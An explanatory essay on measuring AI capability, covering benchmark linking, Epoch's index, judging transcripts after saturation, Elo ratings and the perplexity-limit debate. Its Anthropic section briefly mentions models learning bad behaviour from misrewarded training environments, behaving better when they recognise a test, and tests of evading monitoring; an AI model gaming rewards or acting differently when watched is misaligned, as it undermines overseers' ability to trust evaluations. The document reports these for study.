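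The slope alone can reverse the result. Suppose strong pupils get 80% and weaker ones 50% on a test for nine-year-olds. Four years later, the same two groups again get 80% and 50%, on a test for thirteen-year-olds. If the first test has a slope of 1, the gap at nine is 1.4 units. The gap at thirteen depends on the slope that the test builder estimates for the second test:

| Slope of the second test | Gap at nine | Gap at thirteen |
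|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The gap between strong and weak pupils widens with the lowest slope and narrows with the highest. The test builder estimates the slope from the questions or pupils that the tests share, so a few unusual questions could change what a school district concludes about its teaching.

The choice of unit has a similar effect. On the change-sensitive scale of the fifth Stanford-Binet, the average score rises by 30 points between the ages of five and ten, but by only 10 between ten and sixteen. If growth is steady from five to ten, a five-year-old who is 10 points ahead of an average classmate performs like a child of about six years and eight months. If the classmate is still average at ten and the gap is still 10 points, the child who is ahead performs like an average sixteen-year-old. The lead has more than tripled when measured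 in years, from 20 months to six years, although it is unchanged in points.

School publishers face these problems even though they may have hundreds of questions that thousands of pupils have answered. Epoch AI has far less data.

### Few models and weak links

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible and an average of seven per model. Developers choose many of the tests they report and may leave out results that make their models look bad. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent testers. The index has grown from 38 benchmarks in the paper to 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview*.

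Joining two sets of results may not be worthwhile when they hardly overlap. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, Anthropic has its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect Anthropic's private data to the public data.

Related models are also a problem. Epoch AI's list includes six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming. If all six do better on coding tests than their general ability would suggest, they make those tests look easier than they are. The statistical method treats their departures from the expected scores as independent, so its uncertainty intervals can be too narrow.

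The scale also depends on how benchmark makers group their questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, because the method weights by benchmark rather than by question. They used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied cases where researchers do have results for individual questions. Nobody knows the true ability of a real AI model, so they simulated models with abilities they chose. They based the simulated abilities and questions on six widely used benchmarks and generated right and wrong answers with three versions of item response theory. They then tried to recover the original values with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational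 inference and a neural network.

They covered 18,000 combinations of conditions. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but their model rankings and question descriptions could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal curve. AI data often have both problems, because there are far fewer models than human test-takers and the models' abilities may form clusters.

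The index avoids the first difficulty because it has only a few dozen benchmarks as items, so Epoch AI can use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The unreliable results show that a calculation can finish and produce a ranking even when the data are too thin to support it. They came from faster methods applied to individual questions, so they don't show how large the errors in the index are.

### One ability or several?

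The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability. This works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that such correlations appear when tests cover enough levels of difficulty to separate the test-takers. Epoch AI's list runs from small models of 2023 to the best of 2026. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, so a single number looks more adequate across the whole list than it would among the current leaders alone.

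Different models do lead in different fields. When GPT-6 Astra led the general index, Lee found that it scored 170 on a version limited to mathematics but 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who used the general index to choose a model for writing software could therefore have chosen the weaker one. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern among earlier models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

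A model's index also depends on which benchmarks it does well on. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail questions with different slopes. The same applies to whole benchmarks. For example, if one model scores 80% on ARC-AGI and 40% on WeirdML, and another scores the reverse, both average 60%. But ARC-AGI has the steeper slope and so counts for more. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the first model's index is about four points higher. That is reasonable if both tests measure the same ability, but if they measure different abilities, the index gives one more weight only because its benchmark has a steeper slope.

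### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By Epoch AI's figures, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The difference could reflect faster progress in AI or a change in the measurements.

Ho and colleagues had already looked for a change of pace. Their best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they ran their detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, so a detection is weak evidence on its own.

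Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a stronger case for acceleration. It compared eight kinds of curve, fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and a mathematics index calculated from individual questions. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

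Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may have caused some of this. From 2024 on, benchmark makers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so the index may have begun to give those skills more weight.

In a simplified example, AI has only two skills, knowledge, which improves by 4 points a year, and reasoning, which improves by 16. If the tests give knowledge a weight of 80% and reasoning 20%, the combined score rises by 6.4 points a year. If test makers then reverse the weights, it rises by 13.6. These are close to Epoch AI's two rates, even though neither skill is improving any faster.

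Lewis's evidence is that, on average, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The ratio is about 2 without a correction in Epoch AI's earlier method that pulled the slopes together. A shift towards reasoning could produce this pattern, because reasoning models would do much better than others on the new tests. Lewis thinks METR's time horizons could have a similar fault, because METR combined short, simple software actions with longer tasks that seem to separate models more sharply. If so, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

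Steeper slopes don't prove that the acceleration is false. As Lewis acknowledges, the new benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the formula already allows for it. Older tests might also look less sharp because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the top of those tests. Changing the weights can also explain only a limited amount of acceleration. In the two-skill example, the combined rate always lies between the rates of the two skills, so for it to rise from 6 to 14 through changes in the weights alone, reasoning must have been improving more than twice as fast as knowledge all along.

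Lewis considers WeirdML a useful check because it is a single benchmark that didn't change over the period, and its steady trend fits the suspicion about the other measures. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

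Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up. Developers trained models specifically for these subjects, where a computer can check the answers. The mathematics index also accelerated, although Lewis thinks its acceleration was smaller. There is much less evidence that progress sped up in everything, and Epoch AI itself warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

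### Several abilities, or ratings of each task

Multidimensional item response theory estimates several abilities for each model instead of one. Its users have to decide whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales* gives the example of recognising a person, where a system can rely on the voice if the picture is poor. Other tasks don't allow this. For example, skill at mathematics doesn't help a system solve a problem written in a language it can't read.

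Estimating more abilities for each model requires more data. With three abilities instead of one, Ho and colleagues would have had to estimate 537 capability values from the same 1,324 scores. Results for individual questions can supply more data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to estimate how many separate abilities they reflect. It also finds that 1% to 3% of the questions are enough to predict a model's performance on the full set, so testers could spend the savings on a wider range of tests.

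ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rates what each task demands. One of its scales measures how hard the answer is to guess. A two-option multiple-choice question would rate low on that scale and a request for an exact number would rate high, whatever else they require.

The ratings are based on a task's content, not on other models' results, so a new task can be placed on the scales before any model has tried it. Testers could also compare old and new benchmarks to see whether their demands have shifted from knowledge to reasoning, as Lewis suspects. But a task with a high rating isn't necessarily hard for an AI system, and neither is a task that takes a person a long time. Testers still have to check that systems succeed less often as the rated demand rises, which requires tasks that some systems fail.

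## What can still be learned from a system that gets every item right?

A joint scale needs benchmarks that some systems fail, and such benchmarks are slow and expensive to build. When a system gets every item right, testers can still learn more about it without writing harder questions. They can compare its written solutions with another system's, since correct solutions may differ in quality. They can also make systems compete with each other, or measure how well they predict ordinary text.

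### Reading the correct solutions

Two pupils can both get full marks in an algebra exam even if one finds a short route through every problem and the other reaches the same answers after pages of false starts. A teacher who reads their work can guess which of them would do better on a harder exam. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested whether the same kind of guess works for AI models.

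A transcript is the record of how a model did a task, including its reasoning, messages and use of tools such as a command line. To check predictions based on transcripts, the researchers needed to know how the models did on harder questions, so they simulated saturation with past models and existing benchmarks. They grouped models by half-year of release and, for each group, used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as reference models. A question counted as easy if the three best reference models all got it right, and as hard otherwise.

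Each prediction method received only correct solutions to easy questions, so it could learn nothing from which answers were right. It also had the reference models' solutions and their known abilities. The researchers then compared its prediction for each new model with an item response theory estimate from the hard questions. They tried four methods and a baseline on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, and averaged the results over science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

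| Method | Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The reference models' average ability, whatever the new model | 1.37 |
| Absolute scoring | An AI judge's grade for one solution | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | A numerical summary of the text | 1.01 |
| Text features | Length, writing style and similar properties | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge's comparison of two solutions | 0.26 |

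The typical error, found by taking square roots, fell from about 1.17 units of ability with the baseline to 0.51 with pairwise judging. Suppose a tester expects a model to pass half of a set of questions with a slope of 1. The model will pass 62% of them if it is 0.51 units better than predicted, and 76% if it is 1.17 units better.

Across the four subjects combined, only pairwise judging did significantly better than the baseline. Comparing two correct solutions is probably easier than grading one on its own. The weaker results for length and writing style suggest the judge was responding to more than the look of the text.

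The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it predicts that every new model will be only as good as the average model of six months earlier. If the new models were one unit better on average, adding one unit to every prediction would cut the squared error from 1.37 to 0.37 without using any transcripts. Some of the fivefold improvement may therefore come from recognizing that new models are better than old ones, which is easier than telling the new ones apart.

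The judges did best on long practical tasks. In coding, the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. It also fell in mathematics and science, but those improvements were not statistically significant.

Useful information was spread throughout the transcripts, but which parts mattered most depended on the subject. Removing the reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science but didn't raise it significantly in mathematics. Removing the tool use roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity and had no effect in coding. Removing the messages made no significant difference in any subject. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, which could make the method less accurate in practice. However, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six such models tested on coding with their reasoning hidden, including Claude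 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a new kind of model appears

The researchers also repeated the exercise for earlier periods, and the method failed badly on the mathematics questions of early 2025. They tested eight models from that half-year. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five that were among the first reasoning models and 0.24 for the other three.

The judges underestimated all five, by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. If they expected a model to pass questions with a slope of 1 half the time, it would have passed them between 89% and 95% of the time. The researchers suspected that the long reasoning had confused the judges, so they removed it. The error fell to 3.37, still far above the figure for ordinary models.

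The failures in early 2025 occurred because developers had changed how models were built, which changed the relationship between a model's solutions to easy problems and its ability on hard ones. The judges had learned the earlier relationship from older models. Greater ability alone did not cause the failures. In the main tests, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the best reference model.

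A tester can therefore place some trust in a judge's estimate for an improved version of a familiar model. If a developer introduces a new training method, however, the estimate could be far too low, and the tester could not tell from the system's solutions to easy problems. An underestimate is dangerous because a government or company might apply weaker safeguards than the system needs. Giving the new system a few very hard problems would be a sensible check, since an unexpected success would show that the estimate was too low.

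Hard questions are also necessary because the testers estimated the reference models' abilities from questions that some of those models failed. If every reference model got everything right, the judges could still say whose solutions were better, but the testers would have no ability estimates to help them turn those judgments into predictions. The method can keep an old benchmark useful while somebody builds a new one, but the new one will eventually be needed.

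### Ratings from contests

Chess organisations also compare two competitors at a time. They use a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The ratings of players A and B predict A's average score per game:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Equal players expect to score 50% against each other. A player with a lead of 200 rating points expects 76%, and one with a lead of 400 expects 91%. This is the Rasch curve with different units, and the opponent's rating takes the place of the question's difficulty. After a game, each player's rating changes:

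new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K scales the rating change after each game. A player facing someone rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 0.24, so if K is 10, the player gains 7.6 points by winning and drops 2.4 by losing.

No human has reached a chess rating of 2,900, but computer-chess lists rate the best chess programs, called engines, at around 3,600. Such a rating can be worked out through a chain of opponents, without thousands of games against a human champion. Suppose an engine scores 76% against a champion rated 2,800, which gives the engine a rating of 3,000. If a second engine scores 76% against the first, a third does the same against the second, and a fourth does the same against the third, the fourth engine's rating is 3,600, although it has never played a person.

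Direct games between the champion and the fourth engine would be much less informative. If the champion lost all 100, the result would fit a lead of 1,500 points about as well as one of 3,000. The formula gives no finite rating to a player who wins every game, just as a person who answers every question correctly has no finite ability estimate. In the chain, each engine plays an opponent that sometimes wins or draws, and every new engine can serve as the opponent for the next, so chess programmers don't have to build a harder test separately.

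Errors add up along the chain, as they do when school tests are linked. An engine may also beat its predecessor by exploiting one flaw and do less well against other opponents. Organisers can reduce this risk by having each engine play many opponents. But most modern engines play only other engines, so the estimated gap in strength between them and human players depends on older games in which people could still compete.

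### When the best engines always draw

Chess engines rarely lose, which eventually limits what a contest can show. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that they beat people less through brilliant moves than by avoiding mistakes. Losing a high-level game takes a clear mistake, so two engines that don't make such mistakes almost always draw.

Suppose the stronger of two engines wins 2 games in 100 and the rest are draws. It scores 51%, which the formula turns into a lead of 7 rating points. If it wins only 1 game in 1,000, its lead is about a third of a point.

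Organisers can still find out which engine is better by running more games. Six wins without a loss would be fairly convincing, because if the engines were equal, one of them would win all six decisive games only about 3% of the time. Getting six decisive games would take about 300 games if one in 50 is decisive, and about 6,000 if one in 1,000 is. If neither engine ever makes a losing mistake, no number of games will show which is better, even if one would cope far better with a difficult position.

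Tournament organisers therefore start games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a moderate advantage. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides after the first game. Suppose engine A wins whenever it has the advantage and draws whenever it has the disadvantage. It scores 1½ points out of 2, or 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. From the normal starting position, the same two engines might be 7 points apart.

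The advantage has to be the right size, much as a question has to match a person's ability. If it is too small, both games are still draws. If it is too large, the favoured side always wins. In both cases each engine scores 1 out of 2, so the organisers can't tell which is stronger.

Do these games still measure skill at chess? Lewis points out that the engines would never have reached such positions by themselves, because neither would have given the other that much of an advantage. A programmer might improve an engine's results by preparing it for positions that never occur in its normal games. But defending a bad position and winning from a good one are ordinary parts of chess. Human players do both all the time, because they make the mistakes that lead to such positions.

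Organisers could check whether unbalanced openings magnify a real difference in general skill by comparing the engines' ranking in those games with their ranking in very long matches that begin normally. They could also compare it with the ranking in games with less thinking time, so that the engines start to make mistakes again. If the rankings agree, the difference in general skill is probably real; otherwise, the openings measure something narrower. Either way, the lead of 191 points depends on the openings the organisers chose, so they shouldn't add it to a rating from ordinary games and compare the total with a human champion's.

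The method is harder to use outside games. Lewis mentions ratings based on programming contests and on which of two answers users prefer. But two systems that solve every problem in a programming contest effectively tie, and users can't reliably pick the better of two answers once both are beyond their understanding. A contest can replace harder items only if the competitors create the difficulty for each other, as chess players do. For example, one system could hide a flaw in a program and another try to find it. Testers would then be measuring skill at that game, and would need other evidence that this skill predicts success at ordinary work.

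### Predicting the next word

Before a language model learns to answer questions, its developers train it to predict text. They call this stage pretraining. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers measure how well it does by the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that it gave to the tokens that really came next:

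loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = exp(loss)

For instance, if a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A model that split its probability equally between four words each time, with the correct word always among them, would get the same scores. A perfect predictor would give every correct word a probability of 1, for a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

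Loss can separate two models that tie on an ordinary test. Suppose both models always rank the correct word as the most likely, but one gives it a probability of 60% and the other 90%. Both would score 100% on a test that counted correct guesses, but their losses would be 0.51 and 0.11. Nobody has to write questions or check an answer key to measure loss, because any text that the models haven't seen will do.

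On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of text. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence, and perplexity could be used to define those steps.

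Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. But it is extrapolating from a few models, because nobody had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

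### Why losses are hard to compare

Companies can't directly compare their models' losses, because they test on different private texts and divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split a phrase into four tokens and give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 per token. Another might split it into two longer tokens and give each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39 per token. Both give the whole phrase a probability of 1/16, so they predict it equally well despite their different losses. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the different tokens, but not for the different texts.

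How models divide text may affect comparisons even within one company. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for the change in how its models divide text that came with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

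### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses since 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists them beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

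| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Over the whole period, loss fell and capability rose, as expected, but the gain in capability for a given drop in loss varied. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and capability rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by more than five times as much, but capability rose by almost the same amount.

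Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and its developers reward good results. OpenAI's models show how much this can matter:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

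GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but score 22 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. (The losses in the two tables are on different scales, so they don't show that Claude predicts text better.) *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. A perfect benchmark score has the same limitation.

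The relationship also changes over time. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not accelerated as much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, the capability index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of closed models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially because companies under such a limit would put more effort into other improvements.

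The second objection is that companies could easily manipulate the measure. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could change the last part of pretraining, or test its model on text in an unfamiliar format, and report a higher loss without harming the finished product. To lower its capability score, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie.

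Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a model can learn bad behaviour if one of them rewards the wrong thing. As evidence that stronger pretraining can be safer, Kaplan compares four recent models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

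Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning. If that continues, transcripts may become less useful too, because in three of the four subjects the judges made much larger errors when they didn't have the reasoning.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Unlike loss alone, this combination covers reinforcement learning. But a capability score such as Anthropic's index still depends on a supply of harder benchmarks.

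### The limit of prediction

Loss can't keep falling forever either, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If a text records fair coin tosses, even the best possible predictor can only give each result a probability of 1/2, so its average loss can't go below 0.69, or a perplexity of 2. Ordinary text contains similar surprises, such as a stranger's phone number or the name an author picks for a character. A model that had seen the text in training could do better by remembering it, so testers need text the model hasn't seen.

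Nobody knows exactly where this floor lies for ordinary text, and it differs between kinds of text. Anthropic's unreleased model has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. If the floor for Anthropic's test text is 0.20, the new model has removed about a third of Fable 5.2's avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.10, it has removed about 9%. Close to the floor, even a large improvement in prediction could lower the loss only slightly, much as a better chess engine gains almost no rating points when nearly every game is a draw.

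## Do the distances on these scales have a definite meaning?

A higher score on these scales usually means a better performance, but a scale can rank test-takers correctly without showing how far apart they are. For example, the same drop in loss can reflect a large or a trivial improvement in a language model. Similar doubts apply to IQ points, index points and hours of human work.

### Order, intervals and ratios

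A British committee of 19 members once debated for seven years whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and ended as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, blamed the word "measurement" and proposed to sort scales by how much information their numbers carry. Temperature illustrates three of the types:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
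|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, coldest first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 86 |
| Kelvin | 283 | 293 | 303 |

An ordinal scale gives only the order. Someone without a thermometer can rank the three days by temperature, and could number them 1, 2 and 50 just as well as 1, 2 and 3. An interval scale also has equal steps. In both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the rise from Monday to Tuesday equals the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday.

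A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Celsius has no true zero, so the ratio of two temperatures changes when they are converted to another scale. If Monday is 10°C and Tuesday is 20°C, the ratio is 2 in Celsius but 1.36 in Fahrenheit. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, Tuesday is 3.5% hotter.

Stevens thought that intelligence tests were ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales".

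### The size of an IQ point

A deviation IQ takes its distances from the normal curve, which the publisher chooses in order to turn ranks into points. Here are the same four ranks on the normal curve and on the logistic curve, which has longer tails, with the same average and standard deviation:

| Share of age peers who score lower | IQ from the normal curve | IQ from the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
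| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 84.1% | 115 | 114 |
| 97.7% | 130 | 131 |
| 99.87% | 145 | 155 |

The three steps are 15 points each on the first curve and 14, 17 and 24 points on the second, though nobody's answers have changed. A publisher could defend the normal curve by showing that ability follows it, but that would first require a scale of ability with equal steps.

Russell Warne, chief scientist of the test company Riot IQ, takes the opposite view. He holds that IQs work as interval data, so the difference between 80 and 90 equals the difference between 110 and 120, although ratios of IQs mean nothing. The article cites a textbook for this but no experiment that could have shown the two differences to be unequal. In practice the assumption often does little harm, because a slightly uneven scale tends to give much the same averages and correlations.

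Ratio IQ takes its distances from years of average growth, but the amount of growth in a year changes with age. A baby grows about 25 centimetres in the first year, while an eight-year-old grows about six centimetres in a year. Anyone who stated children's heights as "height ages" could discover this difference with a tape measure, but psychologists have no equivalent way to measure how much ability grows in a year.

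Distances on one scale can only be compared with distances on another. *New method for representing mental growth* expresses growth in standard deviations and finds a gain of nearly 20 between birth and age two and 0.5 between fifteen and adulthood, out of about 31 in a lifetime. These units may also be unequal, since a standard deviation is smaller at ages when children differ less from each other. So nobody can say whether two people's 65-point difference on Form L-M or their two-point difference on the fifth Stanford-Binet was closer to the real difference between them.

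### Michell's challenge

There may be no real difference of a definite size between two scores. Michell (2012) points out in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence as one measures a surface. Binet called it "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", and Terman underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Binet still thought the scale as good as a measure for practical purposes.

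Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks Binet was right. Suppose one pupil can add, a second can also multiply fractions, and a third can also solve equations. The pupils are in a clear order, but the second's advantage over the first is a different kind of knowledge from the third's advantage over the second. If ability is like this, even a better test would not show which gap is larger, because the question has no answer.

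Michell's main criticism in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) is that psychometricians built instruments to measure attributes without first testing whether those attributes have a quantitative structure. Stevens had made this test easy to skip by defining measurement so broadly that any rule for assigning numbers qualifies.

The test Michell has in mind comes from a theory called conjoint measurement. It looks for patterns that must appear if a result depends on the sum of two quantities, here a person's ability and a question's easiness. These invented results show the share of correct answers:

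| | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Middling group | 80% | 72% | 65% |
| Strong group | 90% | 85% | 70% |

The order is perfect, since each group beats the one above it in the table on every kind of question, but no set of distances fits the scores. The middling group does better on hard questions (65%) than the weak group does on medium ones (60%), so the step from weak to middling must be larger than the step from medium to hard. The strong group does better on medium questions (85%) than the middling group does on easy ones (80%), so the step from middling to strong must be larger than the step from easy to medium. Together, these steps imply that the strong group should do better on hard questions than the weak group does on easy ones, but it does worse (70% against 75%).

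### The reply from item response theory

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept much of this for tests scored by adding up points. But they argue that the Rasch model is already a version of Michell's test that allows for chance. In that model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. A gain in ability that raises a person's chance of success from 50% to 73% on one question should also raise it from 12% to 27% on a harder one. Researchers can check such predictions, and they often reject the model because the data don't fit. They can't test the assumption that ability is a quantity separately from the model's other assumptions, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that scientists never test any hypothesis in isolation.

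In the rejoinder *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) asks where the distances come from. If people never slipped or guessed, everyone with enough ability would pass a question and everyone else would fail, and the results would give only an order. An item response model gets its distances from the pattern of errors, whose shape the researcher has assumed. Data from a merely ordered attribute can also fit the model. None of the six textbooks Michell checked mentions that a model may fit badly because the attribute is not a quantity.

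Both sides have a point. When the Rasch model fits, a unit has the same effect on the odds all along the test, which is more than anyone can say for a point of deviation IQ. Rasch advocates can fairly add, as *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* does, that real data will never pass every test perfectly. But even a perfect fit leaves a choice open. The same model can be written as

P = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is exp(ability) and D is exp(difficulty). The predictions are identical, but three people with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now have strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The steps are equal in the first version and growing in the second, and no set of answers can show which version describes ability itself.

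### Dropping the curve

Suppose three AI systems, released a year apart, score 20%, 50% and 80% on a benchmark. To turn these scores into capability, a tester has to assume a curve. The table sets the first system at 0 and compares three possibilities:

| Score | Logistic curve | Each unit halves the failures | Each unit doubles the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
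| 80% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Progress is steady in the second column, speeds up in the third and slows down in the last. Mokken scaling, a method from the 1970s, avoids choosing among these three curves by assuming only that a more capable test-taker is never less likely to succeed. All three meet that condition, so the method can establish the order of the systems but not the distances between them.

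Data can sometimes help to choose the curve. Chess organisations replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are less helpful because different curves fit them almost equally well. Gregory Lewis reports in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for 86.4% of the variation in scores, while a straight line cut off at both ends accounts for 86.8%.

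The choice between those two curves hardly affects the broad trend. The assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope, is more doubtful. Without it, Epoch AI would have roughly what Mokken scaling provides, which is a ranking. Because slopes differ as much as those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, an index point also lacks the fixed meaning of a Rasch unit.

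### A straight line or an exponential?

Lewis's critique, published in August 2026, is about how people describe AI progress. It starts from the premise that claims such as "progress is accelerating" or "this model was a big leap" need an interval scale, and that "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.

Progress has a different shape on each of the two most popular scales. On the capability index, the best models have improved along a fairly straight line, with one bend in 2024, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Yet both scales put the models in much the same order, and the index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. On METR's own tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6% of tasks it completes. So the two graphs show the same progress on axes that are stretched differently.

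Lewis then takes the hours literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. The difference is 426 minutes, more than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, one version update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. The measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% of everything before it. But a better measurement wouldn't remove the problem, because on any curve that keeps doubling, the latest doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together.

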